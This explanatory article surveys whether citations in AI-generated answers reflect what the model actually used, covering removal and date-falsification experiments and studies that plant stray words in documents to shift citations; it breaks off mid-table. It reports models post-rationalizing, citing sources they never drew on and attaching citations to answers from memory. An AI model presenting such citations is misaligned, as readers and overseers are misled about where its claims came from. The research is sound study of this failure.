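# Explaining generative AI answers by tracing them to their sources

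## What does it mean to explain an answer that an AI system has written?

Many AI systems that answer questions in prose also show their sources. A chatbot may place numbered links after its sentences or quote a passage from a report. A system that answers from a company's records may display the database query it ran and the rows that came back. A citation here is any marker that links a statement in the answer to a source. An answer has traceability when a reader can follow each of its claims back to an identifiable source. Researchers often describe such sources as a way of explaining the answer. Those who work in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field concerned with making the behaviour of AI systems intelligible to people, have begun to treat sources as part of their subject, though they disagree about what the sources explain.

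### From question to answer

These systems run on large language models, neural networks that answer a question by repeatedly computing a likely next word (or piece of a word) and adding it to the text. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, divides the training of such a model into up to three phases. In pre-training, developers use a very large body of text, such as web pages, Wikipedia articles and code, to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts missing or upcoming words well. They then tune the model on example instructions with suitable replies, and often again on human rankings of its replies.

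When a language model answers from its parameters alone, what it has learned about the capital of Germany or the side effects of a drug is spread across billions of parameters, with no record of which page it came from. Early versions of ChatGPT had no documents to cite, and Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such models commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

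Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the model writes its answer. A program around the model takes the user's question and searches a collection, which may be the web, a firm's files, a table of records, or a knowledge graph (a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as labelled edges). The search often compares vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode roughly what a text is about, so a passage can match a question even if the two share few words. The program then pastes the best matches into the model's input, below an instruction such as "Answer based on the following content:", and the model writes its answer from that input.

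A statement in a RAG answer can come from a retrieved passage, from what the model learned in training, or from a mixture of the two, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording alone. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that RAG does not produce citations by itself, so developers have to add them. Some developers instruct the model to cite as it writes, while others let it finish and then search for documents that match what it wrote. The citations look the same either way. Of the 126 approaches in the survey that draw on external sources, 58 percent retrieve documents before the writing and 18 percent afterwards.

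### An account, some evidence, or a log

Suppose a resident asks a town's chatbot when the library closes on Saturday. The chatbot answers "4 p.m." and links to a page on the library's website. Someone then asks for an explanation of the answer.

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know how the system turned this input into the words "4 p.m." A full account would show how the question, the fetched page and the parameters each affected the output. A more limited account would be that the answer changes to 5 p.m. when an engineer deletes the page from the input. An engineer who has to find out why the chatbot keeps getting holiday hours wrong needs this kind of explanation.

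The resident wants to return a book and doesn't care how the model works, so the explanation they need is evidence that the answer is true. The library's page provides this, or better, the line on it that gives the Saturday hours. That line would be equally good evidence if the resident had found it without any AI. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "explanation" in this way. In its experiments, an explanation sets out why the answer is correct, without any assumption about how the model arrived at it.

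The town's IT department, dealing with a complaint, would ask for a log of the steps taken. The system searched for "library Saturday hours" and received five pages; or it sent a query to the town's database of public buildings and got one record back. With the log in hand, the department can see whether the search missed the right page or the trouble came later. (A database query is a peculiar case, since it is a step in the log and also fixes exactly which records come back.)

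In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested logs of this sort on AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. They took an agent's runs on fifty airline customer-service tasks and had a second AI model mark each log for six kinds of fault. The agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53 percent of the failed runs and 19 percent of the successful ones. When the researchers instead fitted a statistical model to the fault labels and scored each label's influence, they could rank the faults by overall importance but could not tell what had gone wrong in any particular run. The percentages deserve little weight, because fifty tasks is a small sample and the labels come from an AI judge, but the finding about single runs does not depend on them. Chaduvula and colleagues also warn that the reasoning a model writes out as it works is a self-report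 that can differ from what drove its behaviour, and they recommend checking it against the record of tool calls.

Even a perfect log can show that a page entered the model's input but not whether the page had any effect. According to *ProvenAI* (2026), a paper on measuring how evidence moves through such systems, a model that receives ten passages and cites two may also have been influenced by the other eight.

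What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking and why. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) repeats this point from earlier work, and few in the field would dispute it. Problems arise when a system gives one kind of explanation and its user mistakes it for another.

### The older method: scoring the inputs

Before chatbots, XAI dealt mostly with systems that make a single decision, such as a spam filter or a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The usual explanation was a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the common form. A model f takes an input x with d features and returns one number, f(x). The method chooses a reference input x′ for comparison and assigns each feature i a score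 φᵢ. Many methods require the scores to add up to the difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Suppose a filter gives an email a 0.9 probability of being spam and a blank email 0.2. The scores for the email's words then add up to the difference of 0.7, with perhaps 0.45 for "prize", 0.2 for "click" and 0.05 for everything else. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the input and record how the output changes. LIME fits a simple model to the results, while SHAP averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, a rule from game theory.

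The scores depend on choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a word to be "absent" and which reference to compare with. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So the older method had some problems even on the kind of task it was designed for.

Paragraphs of text add a further problem, because the formula needs f(x) to be one number. Schneider notes that a classifier's label is a single decision, whereas a generated text contains many, one for each aspect a reader might ask about. An engineer can use the probability that the model gives to its whole answer as f(x), but the scores then combine effects on the closing time with effects on the tone and the word order.

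Nobody knows what units the input should be divided into. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool for choosing them by hand, and gives the example of the phrase "made it worth it", whose meaning belongs to no single word. A RAG system may feed the model thousands of words, and a heat map over all of them would not help the resident with the library book. It would also take a lot of computation, because methods that alter the input must run the model again for each alteration. For the most popular models, outsiders cannot use methods that inspect the network directly, because the companies behind them keep the internals closed.

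One response has been to test the effect of changing sources, where earlier methods changed words. *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024) describes a tool that alters the text retrieved for a RAG answer and looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The result is short enough for a person to read.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

One distinction from XAI applies fully to citations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They write that this may be the worst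 case of all if the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg's second example is a hypothetical system that highlights parts of the input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will find the content words more convincing, so they will trust the right answers more than the wrong ones and do better with the system than without it. Yet every highlight is false as an account of what the model did, so better performance by users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

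Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. They also expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful and asked for ways to measure how faithful a method is. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers assess it through proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

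A highlighted word has no content of its own, so the reader learns nothing true from it if it misrepresents how the model produced its answer. A citation can still be useful in that case because it leads to a document. A library's web page, for example, establishes the library's hours whether or not the model used it.

### When truth, support and use come apart

Answer correctness is whether the answer is true, whatever its sources contain. A cited source supports a statement if it backs the statement when read on its own. A citation is faithful if its source supports the statement and also causally influenced what the model wrote. This last definition follows Wallat and colleagues, who also require the source to be among the documents the system retrieved.

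Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. The system fetches one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's night-life. If the model answers "Berlin" based on the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead answers from its training and cites the first document because it agrees, the reader sees the same answer and citation. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, which means citing a source for a statement that the model produced without relying on that source. A post-rationalized citation may also point to the night-life document, simply because it contains the word "Berlin".

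The library question shows the range of combinations. Assume that the library does now close at 4 p.m. on Saturdays.

| What happened | Is the answer correct? | Does the source support it? | Did the source influence it? | Is the citation faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes 4 p.m. from the library's current page and cites that page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model produces 4 p.m. from training and attaches the current page | Yes | Yes | No | No |
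| The model takes 5 p.m. from last year's page and cites that page | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model picks up 5 p.m. from the Friday line of the current page and cites that page | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model produces 4 p.m. from training and attaches a page about a Saturday story hour | Yes | No | No | No |

The third row shows that a citation can be faithful in the full sense while the answer is false. In the second row, the resident has lost nothing so far, because the page is real, it gives the right hour, and the resident can read it. But if the library later moves its closing time to 3 p.m. and updates the page, a model that drew on the page will change its answer, while a model that cited the page without drawing on it may go on writing 4 p.m., with a link that now contradicts it.

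Unlike the resident, some readers cannot judge a source document for themselves, so they have to rely on the process that selected it. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with law and medicine, where the documents are difficult and checking a statement against its source may not settle much. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes the same case for people who use AI as a main source of information and lack the expertise to assess the documents. It also argues that only examining the inside of the model can establish whether a citation is faithful, since the text may be identical whether or not it is. I think support matters considerably more than faithfulness to readers who can check the source, but the order is much less clear for those who cannot.

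The field uses its terms inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work often uses "answer faithfulness" to mean support, with no causal claim, while other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean influence on the answer. A vendor who advertises 95 percent faithfulness may therefore mean only that the cited documents agree with the text. "Correctness" is also ambiguous. "Citation correctness" usually means support, but part of the XAI literature equates an explanation's correctness with its faithfulness.

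### Sources that corroborate and sources that contribute

The word "attribution" is also ambiguous. One community of researchers uses it for finding a source that supports a statement, and another for finding the training data that led a model to produce the statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), written to resolve this ambiguity, calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

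A corroborative test compares the content of a statement with that of a source. The strictest version requires the words of the statement to occur in the source. A looser version requires only a fair paraphrase, and the loosest requires only that the statement follow logically from the source. None of these versions involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

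A contributive test examines how a model's answer would change without the source. In one example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. The test removes one document from the training data, trains the model again, and repeats the question. If the new model answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the original claim no longer follows from the answer. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute by this test, because the answer gives the same diameter in different units. Researchers more often measure the change in the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the original answer, but the loss can change without any change in meaning.

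Some uses call for both. A lawyer who drafts a document with a language model needs sources that confirm the draft follows local law, and those sources need not have been in the training data. The lawyer may also need to know which training documents the draft borrows its concepts from.

Worledge and colleagues define contribution only for training data and leave the contribution of documents in the model's input to later work. The natural way to test whether a fetched document contributed to a RAG answer is to remove it and run the model again, which takes far less computation than retraining. Under this extended definition, a faithful citation is a source that both corroborates the answer and contributes to it.

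### Whether citations count as explanation

Several recent surveys define explanation in ways that mostly exclude citations. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines explainability as secondary methods that explain why a model produced a particular output. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) requires a faithful explanation to correspond to how the model computed its result, however convincing or correct the content. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts its methods by the architecture of the network. Under such definitions, a link to the library's page explains nothing until somebody connects it to the model's computation. Worledge and colleagues had already written that citation methods "do not explain model behavior".

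Other authors treat citations as a form of explanation. Chaduvula and colleagues list evidence and provenance as one family of explanation, alongside feature scores and reasoning traces, and include citations in that family. Provenance here means a record of which data a result came from and how they were combined. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes the provenance of retrieved material among the things that explainability must now address. Wallat and colleagues class a citation that the model writes along with its answer as a self-explanation, like written-out reasoning, and therefore open to the same doubts.

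Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) write in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that systems built on language models often convey explainability through citations. Their own experiment, however, shows that citations do not necessarily explain how an answer was produced. They took a finished answer from ChatGPT, ran a web search on it, and attached the top results as citations; some participants saw links from other people's questions instead. The search results may well have been good evidence for the answer, but they could not explain how ChatGPT reached it, since the answer already existed when the search began.

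Much of this is a disagreement about the word "explanation". Kim and colleagues concede in a footnote that sources could be considered part of an explanation, but treat them separately to keep their results simple. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also distinguishes evidence from explanations, but urges researchers to consider the role of evidence in explaining a model's behaviour to its users. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) sets aside the model's process and judges a justification by whether readers can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is a sensible standard for evidence, but a post-rationalized citation could meet it, and so could the system with the random punctuation marks.

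Whether a model used the source it displays is a question of fact that a definition cannot settle. Research on citations has mostly not measured this. Schreieder and colleagues collected 300 evaluation metrics and grouped them under seven headings: attribution (in the corroborative sense), citation, correctness, linguistic quality, preservation of the original text, relevance and retrieval. None of the seven covers whether the cited source affected the answer. They call for future work on "explainable citations", which would explain the citation itself by telling users why a model selected one source from several candidates.

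## Do the sources shown reveal what the model used?

### How a citation gets attached

A developer can add links after the sentences of an answer in roughly four ways, and the choice limits what the links can reveal.

The simplest way to add sources is to let the model answer from its parameters alone and then search for a document that agrees with the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, the published version of their 2024 paper) calls this generate-then-retrieve. Ding and colleagues attached links to ChatGPT's answers this way. Such links cannot be faithful, because the documents are found only after the model has answered.

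A program can also fetch documents for the model to read, have it write an answer without citations, and then run a separate search to match sources to the finished sentences. The answer may well depend on the documents the model read, but the links come from the later search. Wallat and colleagues count this method as unfaithful by design too. That is slightly too strict by their own definition, because the later search may happen to return a page that the model read and used, although a reader can't tell when this has happened.

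Many systems have the model write citations as it generates the answer. The model receives numbered documents in its input and adds a marker such as "[2]" after a sentence. The marker can correctly identify what shaped the sentence, but nothing guarantees that it does, because the model predicts the marker the same way it predicts any other text.

Cohere trained Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, to answer with citations in four steps. The model predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them. Wallat and colleagues found that in more than a third of cases, the final answer cited fewer documents than the model had predicted it would cite. So a list of citations can be incomplete even if each one is sound. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses the term "citation failure"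 for a helpful answer that does not cite all of its evidence.

The strictest method first selects quotations from the documents, then passes only those quotations to a second step, which writes the answer. If the program withholds everything else, the quotation beside a sentence is the only document text that could have affected its wording. However, the model can still use what it learned in training. A model that learned that the library closes at 4 p.m. may select a quotation because it matches what the model learned, and would have written the same sentence without it.

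### Removing a source and running the model again

The usual experiment for finding out whether a document affected an answer is to take the document away. An engineer records the model's answer with every document in the input, and the probability that the model gives to that answer. The engineer then deletes one document, leaves the question and instructions alone, and has the model compute the probability of the same answer again. The drop is the document's score:

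influence of document i = P(answer | all documents) − P(answer | all documents except i)

The engineer puts the document back and repeats the procedure with the next one.

Suppose the town's chatbot fetched three documents for the library question: the library's page of opening hours, a page about a Saturday story hour, and a council newsletter about the library's new roof. With invented figures, say the model gives "4 p.m." a probability of 0.95. Removing the hours page lowers this to 0.05, while removing either of the others leaves it unchanged. The hours page therefore scores 0.90 and the others score zero, so a link to the hours page correctly identifies the document the model relied on.

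Now suppose the newsletter also mentions, below the item about the roof, that the library shuts at 4 p.m. on Saturdays.

| Documents removed | Probability of "4 p.m." | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| Hours page | 0.95 | 0 |
| Newsletter | 0.95 | 0 |
| Story-hour page | 0.95 | 0 |
| Hours page and newsletter | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Every document scores zero when tested one at a time, even though the answer plainly depended on information that the hours page and the newsletter share. Such duplication is common in search results because web pages copy from one another.

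If the last row also showed 0.95, the model would be producing the closing time without help from the documents, presumably from training. Removing any one document would still score zero. The engineer therefore can't tell from a zero whether the model had another copy of the fact in its input or in its parameters.

*RAGE Against the Machine* handles duplicates by removing documents in groups. Its tool tries removing each document alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until the answer changes or it reaches a set limit. In the library example, it would return the hours page and the newsletter together. Ten documents allow 1,023 different removals, so within each group size the tool starts with the groups that look most relevant to the question. It can also start with no documents and look for the smallest group that produces the answer.

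The same tool also shuffles the order of the documents. In one demonstration, a small Llama 2 model had to name the best of three tennis players from documents that ranked them by different measures. It chose Roger Federer, who led the ranking by match wins in the first document. When the tool moved that document to second place, the answer changed to Novak Djokovic. Citing the match-wins document for the original answer would have been fair, but it would not have shown the reader that the answer also depended on the document's position. The paper works through a few such questions and does not measure how often answers change.

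*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) divides the input more finely, usually into sentences, and deletes many at once. In one example with 98 sentences, it makes 32 random deletions, each removing about half the sentences. After each deletion, the model computes the probability p of its original answer. The method then fits an equation that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) by adding up one weight for every sentence still present. Each sentence's weight is its score, and a penalty pushes most weights to zero because only a handful of sentences usually matter.

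Random deletion also exposes duplicates. In the library example, a quarter of the random deletions remove both the hours page and the newsletter, and without the penalty the fit would give each half of their joint effect. Because the equation can only add effects, it would predict a probability of about 0.81 with one of the two documents missing, when the true figure is 0.95. Even so, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their scores identified influential sentences at least as well as removing sentences one at a time, text similarity and two measures from inside the network. They tested two small models on two sets of questions and one of news summaries. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't run the method because it needs the model's probabilities.

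Newer methods mostly try to save computation or look inside the network. Li et al. (2026), in *Attributing Response to Context*, report that their method is more accurate than earlier methods and does not require fitting an equation. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents a way to find the words in an answer that depend on the input and match them to the documents that contributed to them.

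### One worked example and 7,405 questions

*ProvenAI* separately reports whether the answer is right, whether the cited titles match those that human annotators marked as necessary, and whether removing a document changes the output. Its test set is HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. A small Qwen model answered 53.53 percent of 7,405 questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55 percent for matching the annotators' titles. The model therefore often cited the right articles but gave an answer that was scored as wrong.

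Neither figure measures influence. The removal test needs eleven runs of the model for each question with ten documents, and the researchers switched it off for the full set. Their evidence on influence comes from one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two expected articles. The removal test classed one cited article as influential and the other as weak, and it classed seven of the eight uncited articles as influential.

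The score behind that result is crude. It runs from 0 to 1, with 80 percent of the weight on how many words of the answer change and 20 percent on changes in the list of citations. The ten articles averaged 0.97, so removing almost any of them produced an answer with hardly a word in common with the original. Because no score can exceed 1, that average also means no article can have scored below about 0.65. The "weak" citation was weak only compared with the others, because the cutoff is normally the median of the ten scores. A model that rewords its answer whenever its input changes would produce the same pattern. *ProvenAI* is useful for keeping its three measurements separate, but it does not show how often cited and influential documents differ.

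### Changing the fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) falsify the retrieved documents instead of removing them, which better separates memory from input. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including titles, and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false value, and on memory if it repeats the original. Duplicates don't interfere with this test as they do with removal, because the edit changes every copy.

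After one such edit, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The statement is false, but the citations are faithful. The same model was also asked about the Seljuk Empire, with passages edited to give the date as 1866. It wrote that the empire began in 1037, the original date, and attached two citations even though the passages no longer contained that date.

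Across six open models with up to 15 billion parameters, the share of such answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent, in the smallest Qwen model, to 15.7 percent, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached citations to between 89 and 100 percent of their answers from memory, about as often as to the others. So readers cannot tell whether an answer came from memory by checking whether it has a citation.

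These rates depend on how far the planted value is from the true one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept to its memory in 4.6 percent of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a wildly wrong date is sensible, and is little evidence of how a model treats an accurate page. The smallest changes probably come closest to ordinary use. Abbas and colleagues also report that their first version left the passages' titles unedited, so models could still read the true value there. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

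Without any passages, the same Qwen model could produce the right value for 220 of the claims, but it followed the falsified passages for 191 of those. The fact that a model can answer correctly without passages is therefore weak evidence that it answered from memory when it was given them.

Abbas and colleagues used the same claims to check the removal tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had expected that a statement the model drew from its training would have no influential source. But on the Qwen model, ContextCite's scores were no better than chance at separating answers drawn from memory from those drawn from passages (0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage takes away support for a value without supplying a competing one, so the model can still get the value from another passage or from memory. The test included only 35 answers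 from memory, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the explanation fits the example of the library and the newsletter.

They also ran automatic checkers that judge whether a passage supports a statement, and these did no better. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the support is real. That makes sense for ordinary answers but not for their own test, in which the edit had removed the stated value from every cited passage. A competent checker should have detected that, so the result there suggests a weakness in the checkers.

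### Looking for the source in the training data

When a model does answer from memory, the answer comes from its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that links a model's output to its training text, which contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the system divides the output into tokens and, starting at each word, looks up the longest run of text that appears word for word in the training data. A suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the data, lets it do this without reading the whole collection. It then adjusts the ends of each match to avoid cutting words in half, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, it finds stretches such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

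A match proves that the words were in the training data. It does not prove that the model learned them from the document shown, since thousands of other pages may contain the same phrase. The model might have written the same thing without that document. A match also does not prove that the statement is true, or even that the document supports it, because the words may appear there in another context.

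Tracing can also miss a source the model did use, because the model can learn something from a document and then put it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the match at each new name. For all but short pieces, OLMoTrace could then match only fragments that many files share, and it no longer ranked the true source first.

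*TRAK* (2023) describes "fact tracing" as identifying the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. But the benchmark it uses scores a method on whether it retrieves training texts that express the same fact, so it measures shared content rather than cause.

### Planting words in the wrong document

The experiments so far concern where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues study what makes a model cite one document and not another. They consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. From this definition they derive two consequences that an outsider could test. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or use other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Abbas and colleagues' edits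 come close to the first test, and Wallat and colleagues carried out the second.

The researchers had Command R+ answer questions people had typed into a search engine, with five Wikipedia passages for each. From each answer they took a short cited statement, typically about four tokens long, and added it to the end of another document. Then they ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered document for that statement. In one case the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model kept its two earlier citations and added the Nixon passage as a third.

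| Where the researchers planted the words | Doctored inputs | Statement reappeared | Doctored document cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages exclude every case where the second answer no longer contained the statement. The 273 citations in the middle row are 39 percent of all 702 doctored inputs.

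Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is how often the trap succeeded in the condition where it worked best, so it doesn't measure how common post-rationalized citations are in answers that nobody has tampered with.

They did check whether a doctored document might really contain the claim. Given that document alone, the model reproduced the statement in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with roughly 30 to 40 percent when it had the originally cited documents, so most of the doctored documents probably did not contain enough to produce the answer. The low rate for the original documents also shows that the model's wording changes readily with its input, which makes any test of this kind noisy.

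### The same trap with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to give exactly one citation after every sentence, so a planted document had to replace the original one to be cited. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence.

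When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there and still supported the claim.

Their main addition is a control. A raw rate shows how often the model cites the doctored passage, but the model might have cited some of those passages without the planted words. So they compare each doctored input with the same input minus the plant, and subtract:

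attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main condition, the researchers planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the words restores the original input, and because the model was set to always choose its most likely next word, it gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and the raw rate needs no correction. For passages from unrelated questions, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was about 0.2% (17 citations in 7,625 cases).

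The control matters most when the model had already cited the passage for another sentence. If a researcher counts any citation of the passage in the new answer, the raw rates are 79 to 90 percent. But the model had cited every one of these passages before anyone planted anything, so the control rate is 100 percent, and subtracting it leaves −10 to −21 points. The high raw rates came entirely from how the researchers picked the passages. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, they found a real but much smaller effect of 11 to 20 percent.

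This does not overturn Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent for the same kind of document, because they also counted only citations for the selected statement. But it casts doubt on their decision to keep only the answers in which the statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the four words reappear in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nothing is planted, so a reappearance shows only that the model repeated itself. Much of the remaining gap between the two studies may come from the format, since Command R+ could add a citation without dropping another.

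Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. This training rewards the model when an automatic check finds that its final answer matches a reference. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the doctored passage in the main condition.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
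|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but it could easily have missed one of two or three. The null result is not surprising, because an agent loses no reward for citing the wrong passage beside the right answer.

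The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five passages that someone else had chosen. It is not yet known whether they cite better when they search for themselves.

### What a moved citation establishes

If four stray words can move a citation from an article about Heath Ledger to a cartoon, the marker depends at least partly on matching words. Such a marker is poor evidence of what the model used to write the sentence, even when it happens to point to the right document.

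The answer may still not have come from memory. The model may have read in the Ledger article that Ledger played the Joker, written its sentence from that, and then chosen the citation marker by a separate, cruder process. *How Do LLMs Cite?* makes this plausible for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. It reports an experiment that replaced values inside the network to see whether the citation changed. The experiment identified a set of components responsible for citations, and the findings suggest that the choice of citation relies heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the document mention the same person or thing.

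Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that the model could be following instructions when it cites the cartoon passage. They tell it to answer only from the numbered passages, and after the planting, the cartoon passage does contain the words of the answer. Nobody has checked a sample of the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It seems unlikely for the Nixon speech, but less so for a passage that is already about the Joker.

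The test does not establish that a citation is faithful either. A model could answer from memory and then choose the passage that best supports its answer. Planted words would not change that choice, so the citation would not move even though it was post-rationalized. Some of the 86 percent of citations on NQ that did not move may therefore be unfaithful.

For the same Qwen model, 8.2 percent of answers came from memory in Abbas and colleagues' standard test, and 9 to 15 percent of citations moved on Khan and Bhuyan's Wikipedia questions. These numbers are similar, but they measure different failures, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. When the model's memory and the passage agree, as they do in most ordinary answers, the answer may have no single origin, because either would have been enough to produce it.

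### Does someone who only wants to check a claim need any of this?

The resident with the library book can reasonably reply that none of this matters, because the hours page is good evidence whether or not the model used it. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it merely agrees with a claim it did not produce, but this is too strong. If anything, a model that answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees has two sources instead of one, provided it did not learn the fact from a copy of the same page. When the page is from Wikipedia, it is difficult to rule out that the model learned the fact from a copy.

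The reply is right about a single claim with a source that the reader can open and understand, but it is weaker when the documents disagree. Suppose the answer gives 4 p.m., which matches two of the five retrieved pages, while the other three give 5 p.m. A system that looks for pages that agree with the finished answer will link one of the two, and the link will pass any check of support. A faithful citation can hide the same disagreement if the model used only one page, but a search for agreement hides it routinely.

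Knowing what influenced an answer can also make checking easier. If the model took 5 p.m. from the Friday line of the hours page, a search for support will find nothing, but an influence test may lead to the line that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a version of this by giving a Llama model only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asking it whether the answer followed from them. On two sets of 1,000 questions, the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better this way than with the whole input.

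People who maintain a system have more reason to care which sources influence its answers than people who read a single answer do. For example, a hospital that withdraws an outdated guideline from its document store needs to know whether the chatbot's advice will change.

Wallat and colleagues propose that when a model has not used a document, it should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. That would be honest, but nobody can yet do it reliably. Abbas and colleagues built a detector for answers from memory that compares the model's predictions with and without the documents. At its best, only 45 percent of its warnings were right, and the rest would have flagged sound citations. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their trap during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would probably teach the model to ignore stray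 phrases at the end of a passage, but it could still cite documents it never used.

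## How often do cited sources support the claims attached to them?

It is easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether it influenced the answer, because anyone can compare the cited page with the claim without access to the model. Researchers have done this for more than a hundred thousand claims, mostly by having a second language model make the comparison. The share of claims without adequate support ranges from 11 percent in one audit to more than 90 percent for one system in another audit. This range reflects both real differences between systems and differences in how researchers count unsupported claims.

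### Scoring an answer claim by claim

An auditor splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its cited sources, and judges whether those sources support it. Suppose a town's chatbot writes, "The library closes at 4 p.m. on Saturdays and stays shut on Sundays, and a late book costs 20 cents a day. Builders finished the new roof in May. There is a book drop by the back door." This answer contains five claims and six citations.

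| Claim | Cited source | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Closes at 4 p.m. on Saturdays | Hours page | The same hour |
| | "Library Handbook" | No such document exists |
| Shut on Sundays | Hours page | The same information |
| | Council newsletter | Nothing about Sundays |
| A late book costs 20 cents a day | Fees page | 20 cents for adults, nothing for children |
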